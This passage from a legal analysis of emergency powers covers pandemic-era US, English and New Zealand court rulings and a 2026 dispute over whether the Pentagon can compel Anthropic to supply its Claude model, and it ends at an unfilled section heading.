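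Biden kept the order but exempted children who arrived alone. As the pandemic eased, people's reasons for supporting the policy had less and less to do with disease. In April 2021 Texas sued to make the government expel more people, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *COVID-19 CDC order authorizes Border Patrol expulsion of all persons*. When the CDC decided in April 2022 that public health no longer required the order, a group of states sued to keep it, mainly because they were concerned about how many people would cross the border. A federal judge in Louisiana stopped the government from ending the order.

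Migrants' lawyers won some rulings, but none ended the policy. In September 2021 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that section 362 did not allow the expulsion of families. An appeals court allowed the expulsions to continue in 2022, except to places where the families would face persecution or torture. That November the same judge struck down the whole policy because the CDC had not properly justified it. In December the Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the policy in force while it considered whether the states could join the case. Gorsuch dissented, arguing that the states were using an order made for one emergency to deal with a different one.

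The policy ended on May 11, 2023, when the government let the public-health emergency lapse. By then agents had carried out almost 3 million expulsions, many of them repeat expulsions of the same people. KFF's *Title 42 and its Impact on Immigration and Migrant Families* cites research that found the policy increased repeat crossings.

The text of section 362 gave the CDC stronger support than section 361 had given it for the eviction ban, because section 362 plainly lets officials keep people out of the country during an epidemic. It is much less clear that the section also lets them remove people already in the country and override asylum law. That question was still open when the policy ended after more than three years.

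### Governors in Wisconsin and Michigan

A state's general power over health belongs to the state as a whole, and a governor usually needs a statute to use it. Many of these statutes let governors act alone for a few weeks and then require the legislature's consent. In Wisconsin and Michigan, Democratic governors faced Republican legislatures and soon lacked that consent.

Wisconsin's health secretary, an appointee of Governor Tony Evers, ordered residents to stay at home from March 25, 2020, and in April extended the order to late May. State law authorized the health department in very broad terms to take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases", but the legislature sued. On May 13 the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down the extended order by four votes to three, and bars reopened that evening. The court held that an order to the whole population was a rule, which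 the department could make only through a procedure that gave legislators a chance to block it. It also relied on a state law that forbids agencies to enforce any requirement that a statute does not explicitly permit.

Evers then used a separate power to declare an emergency and required masks from August 1. A declaration lasted 60 days unless the legislature extended it. Evers issued a new one whenever the old one was about to expire, and in February 2021 he issued another on the same day the legislature revoked the previous one. The court ended this practice on March 31, 2021, again by four votes to three, because it let the governor avoid the time limit.

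In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer could act under two emergency laws. A 1976 law required the legislature's approval to continue an emergency past 28 days, and the legislature refused to extend this one beyond April 30, 2020. Whitmer continued under a 1945 law that had no time limit and allowed any orders a governor considered reasonable and necessary. On October 2, all seven justices of the Michigan Supreme Court agreed that her authority under the 1976 law had expired. By four votes to three, they also held that the 1945 law violated the state constitution because it gave the legislature's power to one official with almost no guidance.

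The ruling changed the legal basis of the restrictions more than it changed daily life, because Michigan's health director reissued many of them three days later under the state's public-health code. The code gave Whitmer's administration a narrower power than the broad one she had lost.

### Time in force

| Measure | In force | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC eviction ban, with extensions | September 4, 2020 to July 31, 2021 | Almost 11 months | It expired |
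| Renewed eviction ban | August 3 to 26, 2021 | 23 days | US Supreme Court |
| Employer vaccine-or-test rule | January 10 to 13, 2022 | 3 days | US Supreme Court |
| Health-worker mandate | Early 2022 to mid-2023 | About a year and a half | The government withdrew it |
| Title 42 expulsions | March 20, 2020 to May 11, 2023 | Almost 38 months | The health emergency lapsed |
| Wisconsin stay-at-home orders | March 25 to May 13, 2020 | 7 weeks | State supreme court |
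| Wisconsin mask orders | August 1, 2020 to March 31, 2021 | 8 months | State supreme court |
| Michigan orders without legislative consent | May 1 to October 2, 2020 | 5 months | State supreme court |

OSHA gave businesses time to prepare for the employer rule, which also gave opponents time to sue before it took effect. Two district courts likewise blocked the health-worker mandate within four weeks of its publication, and it came into force only in early 2022. The eviction bans, the border expulsions and the state orders applied within days, so they were already in force while judges considered them. Officials who doubt their own authority therefore have a reason to put measures into effect with little notice.

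### The major questions doctrine

The Supreme Court had long been reluctant to read minor provisions of a law as giving agencies broad powers. In 2000 it refused to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco under its general power over drugs and devices. In 2014 it wrote that it expects Congress to "speak clearly" when it gives an agency a power on that scale. In the pandemic cases, the Court turned this reluctance into a test that it applied regularly.

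The order of the majority's arguments shows the change. In the eviction case, the majority first interpreted section 361 in the usual way, then added that the scale of the ban would count against the government even if the text were ambiguous. In the OSHA case, five months later, it began with scale. Because the rule affected 84 million people, the majority required the statute to "plainly" authorize it, and a reasonable reading was no longer enough. It quoted the eviction ruling as its authority. As Goldsmith had warned, the CDC gained 23 days from the August renewal but gave the Court a precedent to use against the next emergency rule.

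Several facts led the justices to see a question as major. One was the number of people affected, which in the eviction case included 6 million to 17 million tenants at risk. Another was the money involved, and the majority used the nearly $50 billion that Congress had spent on rent assistance as a rough measure of the ban's economic impact. A third was that landlord and tenant law normally belongs to the states. The justices were also suspicious of any power that an agency first claimed decades after the statute was passed.

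In June 2022, in a case about power-plant emissions, a Supreme Court majority used the name "major questions doctrine" for the first time and cited both pandemic rulings. A year later the Court blocked Biden's plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. The plan relied on a 2003 law that lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules on student aid during a national emergency. Six justices found that wording too weak to authorize a program of that size. Even a power Congress wrote for emergencies may therefore fail the doctrine's test if its terms are general.

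Gorsuch made the main argument for the doctrine in the OSHA case. He said that the Constitution gives lawmaking to elected representatives, and that agencies may be tempted to use broadly worded statutes to take on tasks Congress never meant to give them. The Court often says that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". Gorsuch opposed relaxing the doctrine in a crisis, because if judges enforced it only in quiet times, "declarations of emergencies would never end". He also pointed out that Congress had passed several major pandemic laws without including a vaccine mandate in any of them, and that a majority of the Senate had voted to disapprove OSHA's rule.

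The dissenters answered that the doctrine takes powers away from agencies at the moment Congress meant them to be used. Legislators write emergency powers in general terms because they cannot know what the next emergency will be. The Congress of 1970 could not have named COVID-19, so it wrote "new hazards". If judges demand specific words and treat a lack of precedent as a sign of overreach, agencies will be weakest against new dangers. The dissenters wrote that a rule for 84 million workers reflected the size of the crisis. They added that judges know little about workplace health and do not answer to voters if they get it wrong.

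The critics have the better argument about novelty, since an unprecedented emergency will usually call for unprecedented measures, but the defenders are more persuasive about timing. The Court ruled on evictions about 17 months into the pandemic and on OSHA's rule about 22 months in. By then Congress had had time to act and had chosen not to. Neither case shows how the justices would treat a sweeping order in the first week of a crisis, before Congress could meet. Kavanaugh's vote in June 2021 suggests that some of them would take timing into account, because he let an order he considered unlawful run for another month to allow an orderly end.

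## COVID-19 in Britain and New Zealand: orders announced before they were law

Judges in England and New Zealand had to decide whether their governments had acted lawfully in the first weeks of the pandemic, whereas the American rulings on evictions and vaccination dealt with orders that officials issued months into it. In March 2020 the British and New Zealand prime ministers told everyone to stay at home before any law required it. The instruction had been in place for three days in England and nine in New Zealand before it became law.

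### England: three days of advice

On the evening of March 23, 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson gave the British people "a very simple instruction": "you must stay at home". The legal blogger ObiterJ (2020) pointed out that Johnson had no legal power to order this. In Britain, a legal duty has to come from Parliament, or from a minister using a power that Parliament has granted, not from a prime minister's announcement.

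For three days, the instruction to stay at home was only strong advice, and anyone who went out without a good reason broke no law. The University of Kent's *Supplement on The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) 2020* (2020) explains that regulations had already closed pubs and restaurants, but most other restrictions were still government guidance.

At 1 p.m. on March 26, Health Secretary Matt Hancock made the regulations that gave the lockdown legal force in England. People could not leave home without a reasonable excuse, such as buying food, exercising or doing a job they could not do from home. The regulations also banned most public gatherings of more than two people, closed many more businesses and made violations a crime.

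### Three possible sources of power

Hancock used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. Parliament had rewritten the relevant part in 2008, after the SARS epidemic, because the old rules dated from the 19th century. That part lets a minister make regulations to control the spread of infection. Both Houses of Parliament must normally approve a draft of restrictions like these first, but a minister who declares the matter urgent can put them into force at once. They lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. Long parliamentary breaks do not count toward the 28 days, and Parliament had begun its Easter break the evening before Hancock made the regulations. Both Houses approved them some weeks after they took effect.

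The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 offered a broader power with stricter checks. It lets ministers make regulations on almost anything Parliament could legislate on, subject to three conditions known as the "triple lock". The emergency must threaten serious damage, the regulations must be urgently necessary because existing law may not be enough, and they must be proportionate. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can amend them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. If Parliament is not sitting, it must return (ObiterJ, 2025).

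The third possibility was the new Coronavirus Act, which became law on March 25 after less than a week in Parliament. It contained powers to restrict gatherings, close premises and detain people who might be infectious, but no general power to keep the population at home. Ministers could have asked Parliament to include one, but they evidently thought they already had it.

The 1984 act was the easiest of the three to use. The government later defended the choice by calling the Civil Contingencies Act a last resort, since it applies only where existing law falls short. That description is fair, but the condition is also met when ministers cannot find out, without risking serious delay, whether they can rely on existing law. Lawyers were publicly disputing the reach of the 1984 act within days, so ministers could have cited that doubt and used the Civil Contingencies Act, which has stronger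 safeguards. *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, by Moosavian, Walker and Blick, calls the British response a "regression to panic", given that the country already had well-developed emergency laws.

### Could a minister confine everyone?

Prospect's *Why the Coronavirus Act 2020 must be promptly and properly redrafted* argued against the regulations on the grounds that Parliament meant the 1984 act for quarantining individuals case by case, with a right of appeal to a magistrates' court, and not for forcing a whole population to stay at home. Several prominent public lawyers agreed. Some added that confining people without legal authority is false imprisonment, and that Parliament cannot have let a minister authorize it without saying so clearly. Hoar (2020), a barrister, summarized this argument that April.

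The wording of the act gave the critics some support. A magistrate can order a person who may be infected to go into quarantine, stay away from certain places or stop working. A minister can impose the same type of restrictions by regulation, but the act specifically excludes four of them, including "isolation or quarantine".

Simon Dolan, a businessman who lives in Monaco, sued along with an employee and a school pupil. Standing was not an obstacle, because English courts require only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, a looser test than the American one. Timing was a bigger problem, because Dolan filed the claim on May 21, almost two months after the regulations took effect, and ministers replaced them on July 4. Two days later a High Court judge refused to let the case go ahead.

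The Court of Appeal agreed that the case had become academic, but it decided whether ministers had the power to impose the lockdown because they were still making regulations under the same section, and people facing prosecution could have raised the issue in their defense. On December 1, 2020, the court held in *R (Dolan and others) v SSHSC and another* (Burnett, King and Singh, 2020) that the 1984 act did allow the lockdown.

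The judges relied mainly on the opening words of the power, which they thought "could not be broader". The list of examples that follows does not narrow those words, and it refers to "persons, things or premises" in the plural. Giving ministers a power would have been pointless if they could act only where a magistrate could. The judges also thought the four forbidden restrictions counted against Dolan's argument. By ruling those out, Parliament implied that regulations could impose the others on the magistrate's list, including limits on where people go and whom they meet.

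Dolan's lawyers also invoked the principle of legality, under which general or ambiguous words in a statute cannot override fundamental rights. Like the American major questions doctrine, it requires the legislature to be clear, but it protects rights rather than Congress's role. The judges replied that a clear implication is enough, and they found one in the purpose of the 2008 changes, which was to let ministers respond to a widespread epidemic.

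The argument from purpose is the strongest part of the ruling, because a power to restrict people one at a time would be of little use against a fast-moving virus. The judges dealt less fully with the ban on quarantine. When interpreting the act, they did not ask whether an order to stay at home amounted to quarantine. Later they rejected a comparison with house arrest because people could leave home for many reasons, which at least partly answers the question.

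The ruling covered the regulations, not the three days before them. Law and advice still differed after March 26. The Institute for Government, a think tank, noted that official guidance suggested exercising only once a day, although the law in England set no such limit. In January 2021 the legal scholar Tom Hickman was still accusing ministers of blurring law and guidance. In *The continuing misuse of guidance in response to the pandemic* (2021), he argued that this confused both the police and the public and undermined Parliament's right to approve new law.

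### New Zealand: nine days without an order to stay home

New Zealand's government already had suitable powers in section 70 of the Health Act 1956, which certain health officials can use in an epidemic once one of several triggers has occurred. One clause lets them close premises and forbid people to congregate, and another lets them "require persons" to go into isolation or quarantine. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern issued an epidemic notice on March 24, which made both clauses available from the next day.

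The Director-General of Health, Ashley Bloomfield, used only the first clause in his order of March 25. The order closed most premises other than homes and banned outdoor gatherings where people did not keep their distance. It did not require anyone to stay at home, so a person could still lawfully visit a friend's house.

The public heard something much stricter. An emergency alert sent to mobile phones that evening included the sentence "Where you stay tonight is where YOU MUST stay from now on." Ardern told Parliament that the government would enforce the rules, and the police commissioner warned that people who ignored them might end up in a cell. By March 30 the police had arrested three people for persistent breaches.

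Bloomfield issued the missing order on April 3, under the quarantine clause. It required everyone to stay home except for essential movement. On May 13 Parliament passed the COVID-19 Public Health Response Act, which was written for the pandemic and replaced section 70 as the basis for restrictions.

### Borrowdale v Director-General of Health

Andrew Borrowdale, a former parliamentary lawyer, challenged both the nine-day gap and the orders themselves. He accepted that the restrictions were justified and disputed only whether they were lawful. Three judges of the High Court of New Zealand ruled on his case, *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health*, on August 19, 2020.

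The judges rejected the government's first argument, that the announcements were guidance which people had followed voluntarily. Officials had sometimes asked people to stay home, but they had also repeatedly said "must" and threatened enforcement. The judges wrote that they themselves had understood compliance to be compulsory at the time. They also rejected the argument that nobody's rights were limited until the police took action. On that view, a government could forbid people to attend church without affecting religious freedom until an officer arrested somebody.

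The government's other argument, which contradicted its first, was that if the announcements were commands, they counted as a quarantine requirement under section 70, which does not have to be in writing. But Bloomfield held that power, and on March 27 he had publicly described using only the other clause. Before issuing the April order, he told the health minister that it would clarify what self-isolation meant and make sure the police had the powers they needed. The judges held that nobody can exercise such a power by implication or after the fact, because breaking the resulting order is a crime.

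The police had no good substitute. Civil-defense law allowed them to stop activities that contributed substantially to an emergency, but the judges doubted that failing to stay at home would qualify. The police could also have asked a health official for an order against a particular person, but that was hardly practical for ordinary breaches.

The judges therefore found that for nine days the government had limited freedom of movement, assembly and association without legal authority, contrary to the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act. They also found the restrictions necessary, reasonable and proportionate. They considered granting no remedy, since Bloomfield could have made the restrictions lawful by issuing an order and had long since done so. But they declared that the law had not required people to stay home during those nine days, because people facing prosecution ought to be able to find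 out what the law forbids.

The judges were careful not to overstate the breach. Borrowdale had compared it to a 1975 case in which Prime Minister Robert Muldoon announced that employers could stop paying pension contributions that an act of Parliament required. Only Parliament could have changed that law, whereas in 2020 the power to order people home already existed. The same difference separates New Zealand's gap from the American ones in 2008 that only Congress could close. Bloomfield explained the lapse by saying, "we needed to move, and had no time to sort out the exact details."

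Borrowdale lost his challenge to the orders themselves. The judges held that "persons" could mean everyone and that quarantine could cover apparently healthy people, because at that stage anybody might have been infected. Officials had used earlier versions of the power to isolate schoolchildren across whole districts during influenza and polio epidemics. In England, the lockdown was lawful only if it did not amount to quarantine, which ministers could not impose by regulation. Judges in both countries read broad emergency powers generously and reached the same result, even though the wording of the two laws was nearly opposite.

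Attorney-General David Parker said in a statement published by Scoop that all the health orders had been lawful. Borrowdale appealed over the orders and lost again in November 2021, according to RNZ's *Appeal over legality of 2020 Covid-19 level 4 lockdown dismissed* (2021). The NZ Herald reported that the appeal court read the law broadly, partly because officials need emergency powers for situations nobody can foresee.

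### Compliance before law

Most people in both countries obeyed before the law required them to. *Criminal Powers in response to COVID-19* (Oliver, 2020), a barrister's note written eight days after Johnson's broadcast, says that the overwhelming majority of people and businesses in England had taken steps to comply. The New Zealand judges found much the same in their country.

This is weak evidence that the law was unnecessary. Many people were afraid of the virus or wanted to help, but many also believed they had no choice. The New Zealand judges noted that people had complained to the police about neighbors who broke "the rules", which suggests they thought the rules were law. A government can evidently get much of the effect of an order by announcing one, as long as people trust it and assume it has the power to give one. An announcement is much less useful against people who refuse.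 New Zealand police brought 25 charges under health and civil-defense law during the nine days, although the judges did not know how many concerned the instruction to stay home.

Court rulings came too late to affect either lockdown. The New Zealand decision took almost five months and the English one more than eight, and by then both governments had replaced the challenged measures. Neither government faced much consequence for announcing orders before they were law. The English regulations survived, and in New Zealand Borrowdale won a declaration about restrictions he agreed were justified.

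### What the inquiries recommended

New Zealand's official inquiry supported the main decisions but concluded in *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2026) that pandemic legislation could provide "clearer powers, more flexibility and stronger safeguards" for rights. RNZ (2026) reported that the inquiry recommended a law that defines the scope and limits of emergency powers before the next pandemic. In July 2026 the government accepted all 63 of the inquiry's recommendations in some form, but only 21 in full, according to Lynch's *Government response to Covid19 investigation* (2026).

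The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett, published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. It rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to impose a "mandatory lockdown on 23 March 2020" (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*). Even the inquiry dated the compulsory lockdown from Johnson's broadcast rather than from the regulations.

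Hallett was more critical of how ministers made law. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* describes them making decisions through regulations "without the benefit of parliamentary scrutiny". She recommended that Parliament should normally approve sweeping emergency regulations before they take effect, and that regulations made without prior approval because it was impossible should usually expire within about two months. She also wanted a single website where people could look up local legal restrictions and any related guidance, which would have helped in March 2020.

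The UK Government (2026) agreed in its March 2026 reply that Parliament should oversee emergency regulations, but it made no firm commitment, leaving the procedure to whichever government faces the emergency. It liked the website's aim but preferred to use several sources of information. But waiting for a vote, as Hallett proposes, could also lengthen the gap between an announcement and the law.

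Hallett's recommendation on the Civil Contingencies Act addresses that problem better. Ministers could temporarily base restrictions on the act while Parliament passes a specific law. The inquiry asked whether changes to the triple lock or the time limits would make this practical, and the government agreed to examine the idea in a review due by March 2027.

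## The Pentagon and Anthropic: whether a developer can be made to supply its model

On February 27, 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. He announced the order before it had any legal basis, as the British and New Zealand governments had done with their instructions to stay at home. The US government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order. Three days before the announcement, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. He never carried out that threat, so no court has decided whether the government can compel a developer to supply a model.

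### From a contract dispute to a ban

Most of the facts are undisputed, and Judge Rita Lin set them out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". That fall the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

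Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be used in combat without human control, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time whenever they needed an exception. Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps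 control over lawful uses of an essential tool. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and nobody disputed that it could do so.

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or he might use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

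The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced his ban on contractors and ordered his department to apply the label. He made the formal determination on March 3, based on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

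Trump and Hegseth also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon during the six-month transition, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Neither cited a statute. This was the closest the government came to ordering a developer to supply a model, but it did not test whether it had that power, because Amodei had already offered to help with the transition.

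### What the DPA lets a president order

The DPA dates from the Korean War, but it defines "national defense" broadly enough to include energy, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The act originally let the government seize property, a power the government thought too slow to use in the steel dispute. That power expired in 1953, so a president cannot use the act to take a model from its developer. Four of the act's remaining powers could matter for AI.

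| Power | What it allows | Supply an existing model? | Retrain a model? | Stop work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Make a company accept an order and fill it first | Probably, on the company's usual terms | Doubtful | No, though it could crowd out other work |
| Allocation | Direct where materials, services and facilities go | Possibly, in a shortage | Doubtful | Arguable |
| Funding | Offer loans, grants and purchases | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | No |
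| Information | Demand reports, records and inspections | No | No | No |

A priority order was the obvious way to carry out Hegseth's threat. The President can require any company "capable" of filling a defense order to accept it and put it ahead of other customers' orders. In January 2001, Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used this power, together with a natural gas law, to make suppliers keep selling gas to a California utility that was close to bankruptcy. The President can therefore use the power to override a seller's refusal to deal with a customer.

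It is less clear whether the Defense Production Act also lets the government set the terms of the sale. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may usually reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if it does not supply what was ordered. Anthropic could have relied on both exceptions, because it had never sold Claude to the Pentagon without the two restrictions. The government could have replied that it wanted the same software. Lin found that the restrictions existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model. The rules also let the Commerce Department direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

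Anthropic probably had the better argument, because a priority order is meant to decide who gets served first. But the act lets the President require "acceptance and performance" of contracts the President considers necessary, and a court that read those words literally could side with the government.

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because it would demand a product that did not yet exist. The government's best precedent is from March 2020, when Trump ordered General Motors to accept a contract for ventilators. General Motors had never sold ventilators, but it was already preparing to make them. A developer could also argue that forced retraining would be compelled speech under the First Amendment, because retraining changes what a model writes. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as its developer's speech. The priority power also excludes contracts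 of employment, so the government could not use it to stop engineers from resigning.

### Why the act fits a halt poorly

The DPA's drafters wanted factories to produce more of what the military needed, so a priority order requires a company to do work, not to stop. Officials could use government orders to take up all of a developer's computing capacity, leaving none for other customers. But the developer would still be running its models, which would make things worse if the model itself were the danger.

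The best contrary argument relies on the allocation power. The President may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the Commerce Department's rules, an allocation order can require a company to stop or reduce production, or prohibit it from using particular facilities. Officials used the power this way in October 1950, when they banned new construction of buildings for amusement and entertainment to save materials, and in April 2020, when they restricted exports of masks and gloves. A president might therefore declare computing power scarce, decide that defending critical infrastructure needs it more, and order a developer to stop a training run. The law professor Dan Farber reads this wartime law broadly, writing in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026)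 that it seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government".

In both cases, though, officials stopped one use of a scarce good to save it for a more important one, which weakens this argument. The rules allow allocation only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the economy. If officials halted a training run because the model was dangerous and left the chips idle, they would not be relieving any shortage. They could put the chips to defense work, but a judge might well see that as a pretext. An order to the whole industry would also run into the major questions doctrine, since Congress has never clearly authorized a president to shut down AI development through a supply law.

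A developer might still obey at first, because willfully disobeying a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, and challenging an order in court takes time.

Another part of the act might help developers who wanted to pause AI development together. It protects companies from antitrust claims when they make government-approved voluntary agreements for national defense. Before officials can begin arranging such agreements, the act requires a finding like the one Trump made on June 11, 2026, that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. His concern was munitions and supply chains, and nobody has tested whether an agreement to pause AI development would qualify.

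### Has Congress renewed the act?

The Defense Production Act's priority, allocation and funding powers expire unless Congress extends them. One extension ran out on September 30, 2025, but in October 2026 the administration directed money under the act to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), and to oil refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Because the funding and priority powers share an expiry date, this spending suggests that Congress has extended both. It doesn't show whether Congress has also changed the wording that would matter in a dispute over AI.

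These projects are far from the act's wartime origins. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a "general-purpose tool" for intervening in the economy. This history helps the government defend a new use of the funding power, but it helps much less with compulsion, because a company that accepts a subsidy has no reason to sue.

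### The 2023 reporting requirement

President Joe Biden had already used the DPA on AI developers, though only to obtain information. His executive order of October 30, 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, very large models. Until the department set its own threshold, the order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters.

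The legal basis was the act's information power, which lets officials demand the information they need to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey industries. The government can hardly plan for AI in defense without knowing which models exist and how well they work.

Critics, including business groups and Republican officials, argued that surveying industrial capacity is very different from continually supervising commercial products. Safety tests mostly show what harm a model might do, while the act was written to find out what industry can produce. Critics also said that Congress had never decided to regulate AI development, and that Biden was using a defense law to do it alone.

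The reading was improvised but defensible, because a model's weaknesses affect whether the military can rely on it. It became harder to defend in September 2024, when the department proposed collecting reports every quarter, which looked more like permanent regulation than a study. The department never finalized the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before any court had ruled on the requirement. The revocation left the information power unchanged, so a later president could try again.

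The order also did not require anyone to get permission before training a model. If a company had reported an alarming test result, officials would have needed another law to stop the work.

### Two laws behind one label

Hegseth based the "supply chain risk" label on two procurement laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains left military computers open to attack. That law, section 3252 of title 10, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. The Secretary must first find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

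The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude risky information technology from their purchases. Its list of threats is similar but covers "any person" rather than an adversary, and ends with "otherwise manipulate" rather than "otherwise subvert". Challenges under the act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9, one in that court and one in California. It could easily show standing because it was losing government business.

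Lin suspended the measures in the California case on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She held that section 3252 applies to covert attacks, not to a company's open insistence on contract terms. Officials had not explained why milder measures would fail. Their own rules required a risk assessment from the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had provided it instead.

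Lin also held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond first. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in private. But the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years and had given the company a top secret clearance. Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The memo is strong evidence from the time and supports Lin's conclusion better than the angry posts of February 27 do alone.

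The government asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant the ban on contractors literally, because he had no power to order it. She refused, much as the New Zealand judges had refused to treat "must" as advice. Some contractors had already begun looking for ways to drop Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns.

The government won on one important claim. Lin found that Anthropic, which relied on the steel seizure case, had not shown that Trump exceeded his constitutional powers when he told agencies to stop using its products. She still found that the Pentagon and eight other agencies had acted unlawfully by carrying out a punishment for speech, but she left them free to end their dealings with Anthropic for lawful reasons.

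### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the label under the 2018 act while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war.

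At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). This concern is a stronger reason for caution about AI in general than for excluding one company. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

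On September 25, Katsas and Rao upheld the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, gives the fullest account of the judges' disagreement. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive, and said that to "deny" a function could mean simply declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier that forbids certain uses is a supply chain risk whatever its reasons.

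Henderson replied that Congress had in mind "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She pointed out that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable immediately becomes a supply chain risk.

Her reading fits the list better. "Otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage, malicious functions and stealing data, and judges usually read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it, as the Supreme Court did in the eviction case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. The majority's best points are that the 2018 act does not require an adversary, and that courts owe the government more deference over what it puts in its own weapons and networks than over how it regulates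 private landlords.

The government told the D.C. Circuit that the two labels were separate actions under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The statutes do differ, and their wording could justify different results. But the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that officials had violated it, while the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits.

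On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges probably will, because the full court has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain under the 2018 act, but Lin's ruling leaves it no basis for making contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

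### Pressure instead of compulsion

Neither procurement law lets officials order a company to supply, alter or stop developing a model. But the label makes refusal expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In its request for a rehearing, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

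This pressure may often work better than a DPA order, because a company that gives in will not ask a court whether the demand was lawful. Its success depends on how much the company needs government business and whether the government can do without the company. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, which made it easier to exclude Anthropic but would have made it harder to argue that he needed to compel the company. Anthropic refused his terms even though he had threatened it with both the label and the DPA.

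## The June 2026 export-control order that took two AI models offline

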